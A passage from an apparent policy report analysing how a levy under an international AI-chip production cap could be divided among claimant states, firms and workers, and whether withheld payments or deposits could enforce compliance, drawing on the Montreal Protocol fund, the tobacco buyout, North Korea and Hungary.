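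If the panel was roughly right, most of the shortfall will be in funding for HFCs. The panel estimated in its May report that finishing the phase-out of HCFCs would cost at least $451 million, and that $129 million would go to national ozone offices, the agencies and other running costs. That would leave $115 million for HFCs, against the panel's estimate of at least $702 million. At the higher estimate for HCFCs, nothing would be left. Countries could fall behind on HFCs, or they could need much less than the panel estimated, as the donors expect.

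### Where the comparison with AI chips breaks

A factory that received a grant from the fund kept making refrigerators or foam, but with different chemicals. Once it had the new equipment, it had little reason to go back. A chip factory that accepted money to make fewer chips would still have its machines and engineers, and could increase production again whenever the treaty weakened. Illegal use of CFC-11 resumed in China because it made foam cheaper to produce, and the temptation to make unlicensed AI chips would be much stronger.

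The sums at stake with AI chips are also much larger. Nvidia takes in as much in four days as the fund has granted in 35 years, and a cap that halved output could cost chipmakers $100 billion a year in rent they already earn. The fund's rules could be stretched to cover idle machines, cancelled contracts and retraining, since the fund already counts retiring equipment early as an incremental cost. But the rules would be little help in pricing the wealth or military power that a government expects from AI and would give up under a cap.

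Rich countries received nothing from the fund when their chemical plants closed. Most of the states that make AI chips are rich, so the ozone treaty is at most a precedent for paying China. Even those payments have become hard to defend in Washington. When the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it voted 96 to 0 to have the government seek an end to China's status as a developing country under the treaty, which would also end its grants. With a chip fund, the same senators would have to accept much larger payments to China, now a rival in AI.

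The fund's money comes from treasuries, although governments could have taxed a scarcity rent instead. In 1993 alone, the American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals raised more than three times the fund's budget for its first three years, but none of it was earmarked for the fund. Relying on treasuries has left the fund dependent on donors' budgets every three years, as the Kigali meeting showed. It has also let the fund continue after the trade in CFCs ended. A levy on CFCs would have stopped raising money as production ended, while many small workshops still needed help. A chip cap would not aim to end production, so a levy could keep raising money for as long as the cap kept chips scarce.

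The parties to the ozone treaty set its budget by estimating what compliance will cost and then arguing over how much of that to pay. A chip levy would also reverse this order, because it would first raise an amount that depended on chip prices, not on anyone's costs. Without an agreed list of costs like the fund's, states would be bargaining over shares of a very large sum.

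## Who should be paid, and for what?

In the middle estimate, a chip levy would raise $68 billion a year, while the losses from halving chip output would exceed $300 billion. Most claimants would therefore get only part of what they asked for, and many would get nothing. Producing states have the strongest bargaining position because they could wreck the cap, but the cap might also make their firms richer. Excluded states have a better moral claim than producing states but less power. American chip buyers would lose the most, and no levy could cover their losses.

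### Producing states

The practical case for paying the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and China is that a government hosting a key company in the AI supply chain could do a lot of damage to the cap by staying out. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

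But a cap can enrich producers even without payments from a fund. When the European Union capped HFCs, it gave companies free quotas worth billions of euros, and they made windfall profits, according to *Strengthening the F-Gas Regulation* (2020), a paper by ECOS, a network of environmental groups. The table shows whether chipmakers would gain in the same way under the three revenue scenarios for a cap that halves output. Figures are in billions of dollars a year, before company tax.

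| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity rent on taxed chips, after higher costs | 41 | 144 | 448 |
| Existing rent lost on chips no longer sold | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| **Change in profit without a levy** | **−59** | **+44** | **+348** |
| Levy | −25 | −86 | −269 |
| **Change in profit with the levy** | **−84** | **−42** | **+79** |

In the middle case, chipmakers would gain from the cap and lose only because of the levy. Compensating them in full would mean returning half the levy's revenue. In the low case, the levy would raise far too little to cover their losses.

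Gains and losses would also fall in different countries. American designers would hold much of the scarcity rent. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would lose sales, because they sell mainly to factories that are expanding or upgrading, and a cap would leave chipmakers with spare machines. Chipmakers worldwide spend more than $100 billion a year on equipment. If a quarter of that is for AI chips, and toolmakers lost all those sales at a 30% profit margin, they would lose about $8 billion a year in profit. These are guesses, but they suggest that the Netherlands has a better claim to compensation than the United States.

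UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) lists the losses the fund will cover when chemical plants stop making HFCs, including lost profit, compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling the plant. A chip fund could use the same list, as long as it subtracted the extra profit a firm made on the chips it could still sell.

### Taiwan and China

Taiwan could receive money more easily than it could sign a treaty. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to some fisheries bodies as "Chinese Taipei", so a chip fund could admit it on similar terms. China might still object to the fund paying Taiwan. Taiwan could avoid this problem by collecting the levy at its packaging plants, keeping an agreed share and passing on the rest. If it collected $80 billion and kept a tenth, it would have $8 billion.

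A guaranteed share of the quotas might matter more to Taiwan than money. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips gives other countries a reason to defend the island. Halving output would not end that dependence, but a treaty that rewarded other members with new factories would weaken it.

China would gain from the cap as a producer and lose as a buyer. It buys far more than it makes, with about 10% of the world's AI computing power but only about 3% of production. Its loss as a buyer is easier to estimate. In the middle case, buyers spend $400 billion a year whatever the price, so each 1% price increase costs them about $4 billion. Adding up these losses until the price has doubled gives $400 billion × ln 2, or $277 billion a year. China's 10% share would be $28 billion.

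Chinese negotiators would probably also ask for compensation for the chip industry China had planned to build, and nobody could verify the amount they claimed. They might accept production quotas instead. The right to make 10% of the capped output would be worth up to $20 billion a year in scarcity rent, though less while Chinese factories have higher costs. If the fund exempted those chips from the levy, it would lose only about $9 billion in revenue. Other chipmakers would bear the rest of the cost by having fewer chips to sell. Congress would not have to vote for a payment to Beijing, but China would end up with a larger chip industry and more power to break the cap later.

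### Excluded states

A country that makes no chips would pay more for computing because of a danger it did nothing to create. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) argues that the country where an AI company has its headquarters has no exclusive claim to its profits, since AI may also depend on workers, data, minerals and public research in many other countries. The paper suggests several ways to share the money, including royalties, taxes withheld where the income arises, and internationally governed funds.

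If excluded states buy 10% of the world's AI chips, which is a guess, they would lose $28 billion a year in the middle case. That could be too low, because people in those states also use chips in American data centres and would pay more to do so.

Few of these states could build advanced chips soon, so a negotiator might still offer them very little. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their influence to bring in nearly all other countries, offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions where those fail. That would be cheaper and might work for a while, but a government that joined under threat would have little reason to search its ports for smuggled chips.

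Their restraint would also become more valuable over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that mid-sized economies could probably build competitive models by pooling their computing power, though they would need to invest much more to keep up. A cap would make chips harder to get, so these countries could demand less than they could without one. Paying them early would still be wiser than waiting until they had a large data centre to bargain with.

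### Computing instead of cash

Several AI treaty proposals would reward members with computing power rather than money. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the AI frontier. The review cites a suggestion that leading states might like it too, because it could increase their share of the world market. The International AI Agency proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would promote access to AI as well as check compliance, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy.

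Under a cap, giving away computing power would cost a fund no less than giving cash of the same value. If the fund bought 2% of the capped output for excluded states, it would get about 445,000 H100-equivalents for $8 billion. Economists usually prefer cash because recipients can choose how to spend it. With the same $8 billion in cash, one country could buy chips and another could fund clinics. Computing power has the advantage that its value rises with the price of chips, so the cap could not erode the gift. Politicians in rich countries may also find it easier to defend, especially if their own companies supply it.

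Split among 100 countries, the chips would come to about 4,450 each. That would be enough for a useful national data centre. It would also be risky, because 4,450 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about a week. The fund could reduce this risk by keeping the chips in a few monitored centres and giving each country time on them over the internet.

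Remote access could leave poor countries dependent on whoever ran the centres. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends open standards, software that can move between suppliers, and contracts that protect users' data and models. It also proposes that development banks and donors help pay for poorer countries' access, and that independent reviewers check who gets it. Without such rules, donated computing could mostly win customers for an American or Chinese cloud company.

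### The tobacco buyout

Governments have compensated an industry for lost scarcity rent before. From the 1930s until 2004, the US government limited how much tobacco each farm could sell, which kept the price above farmers' costs. The extra profit went to the quota's owner, who was often not the grower. By 2002, about 57,000 farms grew tobacco, and most of them rented extra quota from some 359,000 owners who grew none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*.

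In October 2004 Congress abolished tobacco quotas and promised $9.6 billion over ten years to the people who had owned or used them. According to *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach 2005), owners received $7 for each pound of quota, or $6.7 billion in all, and active growers received $3 a pound, or $2.9 billion. Tobacco companies funded the payments through a charge of about 5 cents on a pack of cigarettes.

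The final law's price of $7 a pound was generous. In Kentucky, quota sold for an average of $2.58 a pound in 2001 and rented for 62 cents a year. At 5% interest, those prices imply that buyers expected only about five more years of rent. The law paid owners 2.7 times the Kentucky price, so it compensated them for many years of rent that buyers had not expected quota to earn. Most of the bills in Congress had offered $8, which is the value of 40 cents a year forever at the same interest rate (0.40 ÷ 0.05).

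Growers and owners in North Carolina and Kentucky received two-thirds of the buyout money. Pennsylvania and Maryland got nothing because their farmers had left the quota programme many years earlier. An earlier bill included aid for tobacco communities, but the final law did not. The companies that paid for the buyout also benefited, because leaf became cheaper. One analyst estimated that they would recover the cost of a larger, $15 billion buyout in about 14 years.

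Some of the aid to tobacco growers before 2004 ended up with landlords. Quotas fell by more than half after 1997, so Congress and the cigarette companies sent growers money. According to the Congressional Research Service, this aid was the main reason that growers could afford higher rents as they bid against each other for the remaining quota. Grants to help universities and start-ups buy chips under a cap would also push up the price, since the supply would be fixed, and quota holders would collect much of the money.

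The buyout also shows how expensive it is to take back quotas that the government gave away. Owners received about 12 times their quotas' annual rent. At that multiple, if the government gave away chip quotas that earned $200 billion a year, buying them back would cost $2.4 trillion. Auctioning quotas one year at a time would avoid creating a long-term claim that the government might later have to buy out.

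### Cloud companies, AI developers and workers

Cloud companies need no compensation, because a cap could add hundreds of billions of dollars to the value of the chips they already own. AI developers that rent their computing have a better case, since they would face higher bills without owning the assets that rose in value. They might also seek compensation for models they could no longer train, but those losses would be very hard to value because unbuilt models, unlike tobacco quota, have no market price. American courts also rarely make the government compensate a business for a regulation that only reduces its expected profits.

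Compensating workers would cost much less. Scher and colleagues count nearly 900,000 staff at ten large hardware companies. If a cap eliminated a tenth as many jobs, giving each of those 90,000 people $100,000 would cost $9 billion, or $3 billion a year for three years. The tobacco buyout paid nothing to hired farm workers, so the treaty would need to provide for workers explicitly.

### Equal shares, losses or power?

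The simplest way to divide the money is to pay every person the same amount. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments slow AI down, countries follow a policy called Plan A. They limit the output of computing power and robots, auction the permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The dividend matters a great deal in this scenario because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes Plan A in its survey of ways to share AI income.

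Which countries' citizens receive the money also matters. A levy raising $68 billion a year would give each American about $200, or each person in the world about $8. The table compares an equal worldwide dividend with two other rules, in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per head | 3 | 11 | 54 |
| In proportion to chips bought | 49 | 7 | 12 |
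| Split between the two strongest states | 34 | 34 | 0 |

Equal payments per person would send about $12 billion a year to India and less than $200 million to Taiwan. Most people would call that fair, but it would give the producing states almost no reason to join. Payments proportional to losses would send most of the money to the United States, and much of it to cloud companies that had already gained from the cap.

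Dividing the money by bargaining power would probably bring in the states that matter most, but it would also make the treaty less legitimate. In *AI 2040*, a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" decides which training practices are unsafe. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that such a deal is merely a way for the strong to use force while well informed. The same objection applies to money. If Washington and Beijing split the levy, other governments would have good reason to call the treaty a cartel.

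Another rule, from international tax talks, divides profits by where the customers are. Under this proposal, known as Pillar One, the customers' countries could tax a quarter of the largest multinationals' profits above a 10% margin. Nvidia's profit on AI chips above that margin is about $200 billion a year, and a quarter of that is $50 billion. Countries outside the United States, which buy 28% of the chips, could tax $14 billion of it. At a 25% rate, they would collect $3.5 billion between them. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests gradually raising the taxable share from a quarter to as much as a half, but even the more modest Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

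### When payment rewards the wrong act

Some chemical plants found they could make more money by destroying a waste gas than by selling their product. The gas, HFC-23, is a by-product of making a common refrigerant called HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's credit scheme, destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, because a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Destruction cost about €0.17 per credit, according to EIA (2010), or €2,000 per tonne. At €12 each, the credits for that tonne were worth €140,000.

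A plant whose HFC-23 waste equalled 3% of its refrigerant output could earn about €4,200 in credits for each tonne of refrigerant it made. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. Russian factories also produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for it under a related scheme. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that at one factory, waste of another potent greenhouse gas rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% after credits became available. Schneider estimates that the Russian plants received 28 million to 33 million credits too many.

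The rules in developing countries were better than this history suggests. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that most plants could earn credits only up to a fixed baseline and that new plants could not join. But officials announced the scheme in 2003 and based the baseline on output up to 2004, so managers had a year or more to raise it by making extra gas. The baseline then stayed fixed while output would probably have grown, so some real cuts earned no credits. Munnings and colleagues conclude that the two errors roughly cancelled out and that the projects had little effect on total emissions.

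China taxed the windfall at 65% and every eligible plant still took part, which suggests that governments could have paid much less for the same result. The Multilateral Fund, which pays costs rather than market value, has prevented emissions for an average of $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to EIA's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024). That is far below €12, although the two figures cover different gases and projects.

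Payment also gave the plants leverage. Nichols reports in *World facing "climate bomb" of super-greenhouse gases* that some producers threatened to release the gas after the European Union banned the credits from its market. Truthout's *Don't Pay Polluters* concludes that polluters should pay, for instance through auctioned permits. Auctioning chip quotas would follow this principle, but it would not persuade an unwilling state to join.

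### Factories built to stand idle

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, explains why refusing to pay for harmful projects may not work, and his argument also applies to chip factories. Suppose a factory would cost $20 billion to build and earn only $15 billion, so no government would build it for its earnings. If a government builds it anyway, and other states believe its chips would do them $40 billion of harm, they would rather pay $25 billion to keep it idle than let it run. The government that built it then makes a $5 billion profit.

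The other states could announce beforehand that they would never pay. But once the factory was built, they would rather pay than live with its chips, so the announcement would be hard to believe. Calel finds that repeating the game does not solve this problem. The payers therefore have to bind themselves in advance.

Compensation can be calculated from a fixed baseline date. The 2004 tobacco law based payments on the quotas of 2002, when nobody could know the law's final terms. The Multilateral Fund used a cut-off of July 1995 for earlier chemicals. In December 2024, it set the cut-offs for HFC factories at the start of 2020 for one group of countries and the start of 2024 for another.

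Countries would find it harder to agree on an old date for AI chips. At recent growth rates, output two years ago was a sixth of today's. China, whose industry is newer, would complain that an early baseline rewarded Taiwan and the United States for starting first. A treaty could instead count the factories and lithography machines that existed on the chosen date. ASML knows where it has delivered its machines, and a government could not inflate its machine count as easily as it could inflate output by running a factory at full speed for a year.

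The fund could also pay only costs that auditors have checked, and pay more for dismantling a machine than for switching it off. It should avoid a minimum payment for each firm, because one owner could collect it many times by setting up shell companies. The European HFC rules exempted small importers from the quotas, and ECOS reports that one Chinese consortium set up hundreds of shell companies to use the exemption.

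### A ledger of claims

The table uses the middle case, and all the sums are rough.

| Claim | Billions of dollars a year | Overlaps and rivals |
|---|---|---|
| American chip buyers' losses | 200 | More than the whole levy |
| Chinese buyers' losses | 28 | China could take quotas instead |
| Other buyers' losses | 50 | About 28 for excluded states |
| Chipmakers' lost profit | 42 | Mostly a demand to return the levy |
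| Toolmakers' lost profit | 8 | Small, but the Netherlands and Japan could insist |
| Displaced workers | 3 | For three years only |
| Inspections | 0.5 | Needed before anyone can verify other claims |

The claims total about $330 billion, almost five times the revenue. The $28 billion for excluded states would include $8 billion for computing. The table omits idle foundries and memory plants because the revenue estimate already leaves the industry $40 billion a year for them and other unavoidable costs. Paying for them from the fund as well would compensate their owners twice.

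The claims of American buyers and chipmakers are the easiest to reject, because American buyers include the owners of most installed chips and chipmakers would mostly be asking for their own tax back. Paying excluded states, Chinese buyers, toolmakers, workers and inspectors would then take about $68 billion, the entire middle estimate, and leave nothing for the US government, whose consent the cap needs most. If Washington kept half, China could use its bargaining power to claim most of the remaining $34 billion, and excluded states might get only the computing.

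If revenue were only $19 billion, the low estimate, the fund could pay for inspections, workers, toolmakers and the computing, which would cost less at a lower chip price. About $2 billion would be left for China.

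## Can a fund enforce a treaty by withholding money?

A fund can threaten to stop paying any state that breaks the treaty. The threat works best on a government that needs the money and has little to gain by cheating. In the 1990s, Mauritania quickly reported its data under the Montreal Protocol because of such a threat. The threat of losing money did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and Hungary's government let more than €2 billion of European money lapse rather than meet the conditions for receiving it. Under a chip cap, the states best able to cheat would be the hardest to deter, because some would receive nothing from the fund and others might expect to gain more from cheating than from any payment. Deposits that states forfeit if they cheat could deter more of them, but only if those states first agreed to pay the deposits.

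### How large the threat must be

Suppose a state would gain *G* by cheating. It has a chance *p* of getting caught, in which case it loses future payments that are worth *V* today. If it keeps its gain either way, cheating does not pay as long as

*G* < *p* × *V*

*V* is less than the sum of the payments because money due later is worth less than money now. At an interest rate of 5%, $5 billion due in one year is worth $4.8 billion today, and $5 billion due in ten years is worth $3.1 billion. Ten yearly payments of $5 billion are worth about $38.6 billion today. With an even chance of detection, the threat of losing them deters any violation worth up to about $19.3 billion.

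The threat is stronger if a state that is caught also loses its gain, for instance because inspectors remove the illegal chips. The state then keeps *G* only if it escapes detection, so the condition becomes (1 − *p*) × *G* < *p* × *V*. With the same payments and even odds of detection, the fund could deter cheating that would gain a state up to $38.6 billion.

Slow detection weakens the threat. In the invented chip market, a state that made 500,000 chips above its quota would earn $14 billion a year. If it could be exposed after one year, it would risk nine remaining payments for one year's profit, and at even odds of exposure its expected loss would exceed that profit. If it could be exposed only after two years, cheating would pay, because the profit would be worth $26 billion and the expected loss, half the value of the eight remaining payments, would be less than $15 billion.

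### States the threat cannot reach

If a state receives nothing from the fund, *V* is zero and the fund cannot deter it. Under a chip cap, the United States might well pay in more than it got back. Taiwan might collect the levy at its own packaging plants and keep an agreed share, and no international body could stop it. The other members could instead suspend a producing state's quotas, but suspending Taiwan's would leave everyone else without chips.

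The fund would also struggle to deter a government that expected a decisive advantage. In an earlier example, cheating had a 5% chance of winning a lead worth $1 trillion, for an expected gain of $50 billion. If cheating had a 50% chance of being detected, the fund would have to pay the government about $13 billion a year for ten years to deter it. If the government thought it had a 20% chance of winning the lead, the fund would have to pay that one state $52 billion a year, or about three-quarters of the levy's middle revenue estimate. Even that might be too little, because the government might expect that winning would make it too rich to miss the payments and too powerful for anyone to punish.

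### The ozone treaty's mild penalties

The Montreal Protocol has had a procedure for handling violations since 1990. An Implementation Committee questions governments that fall behind and recommends what to do, and a meeting of all the parties decides. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor 1996) reviews the procedure's first five years. Most of the early cases concerned developing countries that had not reported how much of the controlled chemicals they used in the year on which their limits were based. Embarrassment was often enough to make countries report. When the committee summoned nine countries in 1993 to explain themselves, five produced the data at the meeting or shortly before it.

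In 1994 the parties decided to cut off Multilateral Fund grants to countries that still had not reported their baselines. The fund had to threaten only Mauritania, which complied almost at once. The decision did not cover yearly data, and in 1995 about half of all parties had not reported their 1993 figures. The contrast suggests the threat helped, although the fund was also paying countries to collect baseline data. But reporting a number takes little effort, so Mauritania had almost nothing to gain by refusing.

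Russia was a harder case. In 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in warning that they might miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for giving up nearly all CFCs, and asked for five more years. None of them counted as a developing country, so the money available to them came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund. The GEF held back new projects in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine until the committee approved their plans for returning to compliance. Russia, which had ignored repeated requests for even rough estimates of its baseline, then supplied the data. The parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objections.

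The GEF later granted Russia about $60 million, and several governments gave extra money to close its CFC plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Russia therefore took roughly the five extra years it had asked for, with financial help, which was hardly a punishment. But its economy had collapsed, and refusing to pay would probably have kept the plants open longer.

The Multilateral Fund later wrote penalties into its multi-year grants. Under its standard agreement for phasing out HCFCs, a country that misses a target loses its right to the next instalment, and the Executive Committee may cut the grant by a set amount for each excess kilogram. A common rate is $180, so a country 10 tonnes over its limit could lose $1.8 million. But many agreements limit the cut to the size of the instalment the country is requesting, and the committee can restore funding once the country meets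 its obligations.

These clauses were little use against the illegal CFC-11 in China. In 2019 scientists estimated from air samples that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than it had before 2013. By then the fund had paid out its grant for closing China's CFC plants, so it could no longer withhold that money. It had later agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013). At $180 a kilogram, the extra CFC-11 would have cost China $1.26 billion a year, more than three times the HCFC grant.

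The parties asked for more research and questioned China about its enforcement, but they never formally found it in breach, and its grants continued. China cracked down anyway. The HCFC grant averaged only about $23 million a year, so China was probably more worried about its reputation than about losing the money.

The parties were just as cautious in November 2026, when they discussed HFC-23, the waste gas that some factories once earned carbon credits for destroying. Scientists have measured far more of it in the air than countries report releasing. NRDC, an American environmental group, cites studies suggesting that eastern and northern China could account for 20% to 50% of the gap. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or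 on stronger measures against illegal trade.

### Oil and reactors for North Korea

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States that it would shut down its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stop building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern reactors that were less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was running. The new reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, with South Korea and Japan paying most of it.

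Inspectors monitored the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, which were worth less than $100 million a year. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted Yongbyon. The United States and its partners suspended work on the reactors a year after stopping the oil. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

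The decision to stop the oil is still controversial. Critics say the partners gave up a working freeze on plutonium to punish a uranium programme that was years from producing a bomb. Defenders reply that no government should keep aiding a state it has caught cheating. The partners could have avoided this choice by tying each benefit to a separate promise. They could have suspended the reactors over the uranium and kept sending oil for as long as Yongbyon stayed shut. A chip treaty could do the same by paying separately for, say, admitting inspectors and keeping within a quota.

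North Korea also had reason to doubt the other side. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, many years behind schedule, and the oil often arrived late because Congress was slow to fund it.

### The European Union and Hungary

The European Union has withheld much larger sums. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022) found that Hungary had failed to stop irregularities and conflicts of interest in public contracts. Many contracts had only one bidder, and the European Commission's data showed that firms linked to the ruling party had become more likely to win them. Hungary promised 17 remedies, including a new Integrity Authority. The Commission wanted to freeze 65% of the funding for three programmes, but the member governments on the Council reduced this to 55%, or €6.3 billion.

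At first Hungary seemed to be complying. According to Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026), it had met many of the conditions by spring 2023, and a full agreement looked close that autumn. In 2024 its government began to treat the conditions as a political fight. The Hungarian minister for EU affairs spoke of seeking "reparations" in the EU's next seven-year budget, which every member government must approve.

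In December 2023, between those two phases, the Commission made Hungary eligible for another €10.2 billion that it had frozen under separate rules on judicial independence. Some members of the European Parliament suspected the Commission did this to get Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to drop his veto on aid to Ukraine (Euronews, 2026). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) advised the court to annul the decision because the Commission had allowed payment before the required reforms were in force. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta did not think the Parliament had proved that the Commission misused its powers. Once Hungary had access to the larger sum, it had less reason to meet the remaining conditions.

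Hungary permanently lost €1.04 billion in suspended EU funds at the end of 2024 and another €1.08 billion a year later. Fortune (2025) describes the 2024 loss as the first time the EU had enforced such a measure. The money lapsed automatically because EU rules do not let suspended funds return to the budget after two years. Governments reluctant to punish Hungary only had to leave the suspension in place, without voting for the loss itself.

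Voters then replaced the government. In April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which had campaigned on getting Hungary's EU money released, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament (Wahl, *Hungary*, 2026). The new government said it had amended more than 100 laws, and in October the Council released the remaining €4.2 billion (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). In November the Commission partly cleared a separate €10 billion payment from the EU's recovery fund (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

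The freeze may have helped Magyar win, but Hungarians had other reasons to want change after 16 years of Orbán. Two legal scholars, John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, warned in May that the EU should wait until Hungary was applying its new laws. They thought the Commission had moved too fast in Poland after its 2023 election. Wahl reports that in July the Commission found Hungary still had few prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases.

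Hungary's example is less encouraging for a chip treaty, because withholding money did not change Orbán's mind and China's leaders do not face an opposition party that could campaign on getting payments back.

### Why the threat loses force

The $19.3 billion in the first example assumes that a state caught cheating loses every remaining payment and that an honest state receives them all. Neither is likely. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with the chance of detection kept at 50%.

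| Assumption | Value of the payments at risk | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $38.6 billion | $19.3 billion |
| The fund resumes payment after two years | $9.3 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Each year, a 10% chance that donors stop paying for good | $23.6 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Only five payments remain | $21.6 billion | $10.8 billion |
| The government discounts the future at 20% a year | $21.0 billion | $10.5 billion |

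Resuming payment does the most damage, and donors often have good reason to do it. Suppose a state's restraint is worth $8 billion a year to donors who pay $5 billion for it. If they stop paying and the state stops restraining itself, they lose a net $3 billion a year, so they would rather make a new deal. They may make the same deal repeatedly. The economist Paul Collier wrote that Kenya's government sold one agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in 15 years and reversed it each time after receiving the money.

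Donors also have other business with the state they are supposed to punish. The EU, for example, needed Hungary's vote on Ukraine. Washington and Beijing would have trade, Taiwan and other disputes to settle, and either could offer to overlook a breach in return for a concession elsewhere. A chip fund could make this harder by copying the EU's automatic deadline, so that a suspended payment lapsed unless members voted in time to restore it. Once the money had lapsed, though, the state could no longer get it back by complying.

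Cutting off money can also make compliance impossible. Victor found that grants for collecting data did more to improve reporting by developing countries than the Implementation Committee did, so a fund that stopped those grants would lose the information it needed. Victor also warned that too many cut-offs could push an important group of countries into making the chemicals outside the treaty. A chip fund should therefore keep paying for a country's inspections, customs checks and records even after stopping its other payments.

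Sometimes the donors break their promises first. By the mid-1990s, governments had failed to pay $119 million, or 22%, of their agreed contributions to the Multilateral Fund. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of that while asking the GEF for help. Italy and Portugal had persistently failed to pay. Victor reports that most donors considered the contributions binding but the United States considered them voluntary, and that nobody wanted to settle the question in case the agreement collapsed. The committee never put the unpaid contributions on its agenda.

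A levy on chips would make the fund less dependent on donors' budgets, but the revenue could fall by more than half in a bad year. If a state received $2 billion instead of the $5 billion it expected, it would have less to lose by cheating and could say that the fund had broken its commitment.

### Deposits that cheats forfeit

States could instead pay a deposit at the start and get it back if they comply. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, proposed such a scheme for groups with no authority that can punish free riders. Players first choose whether to pay a deposit. If everyone pays, those who then contribute an agreed share to the public good get their deposits back, and the rest forfeit theirs. If any player refuses to pay, the others get their deposits back and nobody is bound.

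The example of ten identical states from the section on side payments shows why this could work. Restraint costs a state 2.5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. Suppose each pays a deposit of 2. A state that broke its promise would save 2.5 but lose the deposit and the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, leaving it 0.5 worse off. Refusing to pay the deposit would not help either, because the scheme would collapse and the state would get nothing instead of 7.5. Gerber and Wichardt show that, with suitable deposits, paying in and then contributing in full is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing course alone.

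The rule that one refusal cancels everything is the weak point. It is as hard to believe as Chander and Tulkens's threat to end all cooperation after one state leaves, because the other nine states would still gain from a scheme of their own. A state that expected them to set one up would refuse to pay. For a chip cap, the rule would be more believable if it applied only to the half-dozen producing states, since a cap without one of the most important producers might not be worth having.

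Deposits have several advantages over yearly payments. They could bind the United States and other rich countries that would receive nothing from the fund. They would not shrink as the treaty approached its end, and they would not depend on donors. They would cost honest states little, because the fund could invest the money and pay those states the interest.

The deposits would still have to be large. The deterrence condition is the same, with the deposit in place of *V*, so deterring a gain of $19.3 billion at even odds would take a deposit of $38.6 billion. Deterring the expected gain of $50 billion from a possible lead in AI would take $100 billion. China could afford that, with more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, but many smaller states could not afford a useful deposit. The fund could instead build up a deposit for these states from their share of the levy. If it owed a state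 $5 billion a year and held back the first four payments at 5% interest, it would have $21.6 billion to withhold by the end of the fourth year, but very little in the first year.

Honest states would also worry about false accusations. If a state had deposited $40 billion and faced a 2% chance each year of being wrongly found in violation, it would lose an average of $800 million a year. It would therefore demand strong proof before anyone could take its money, which would make it easier for real cheats to escape. The treaty should not give forfeited deposits to the other members, because they would profit from a guilty verdict.

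The rules would also have to cover states that leave. Canada announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol, which spared it from buying carbon credits that its government said would cost about C$14 billion. If a state could get its deposit back by giving notice, it would withdraw before breaking the cap.

China would be unlikely to trust an American or European bank to hold the money. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia kept fighting, but this is a poor test of whether deposits deter, because Russia had not agreed to put that money at risk and may not have expected to lose it. Other governments learned from the freeze that money held abroad is safe only while they have good relations with the country that holds it.

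## Could chip levies pay for an international verification body?

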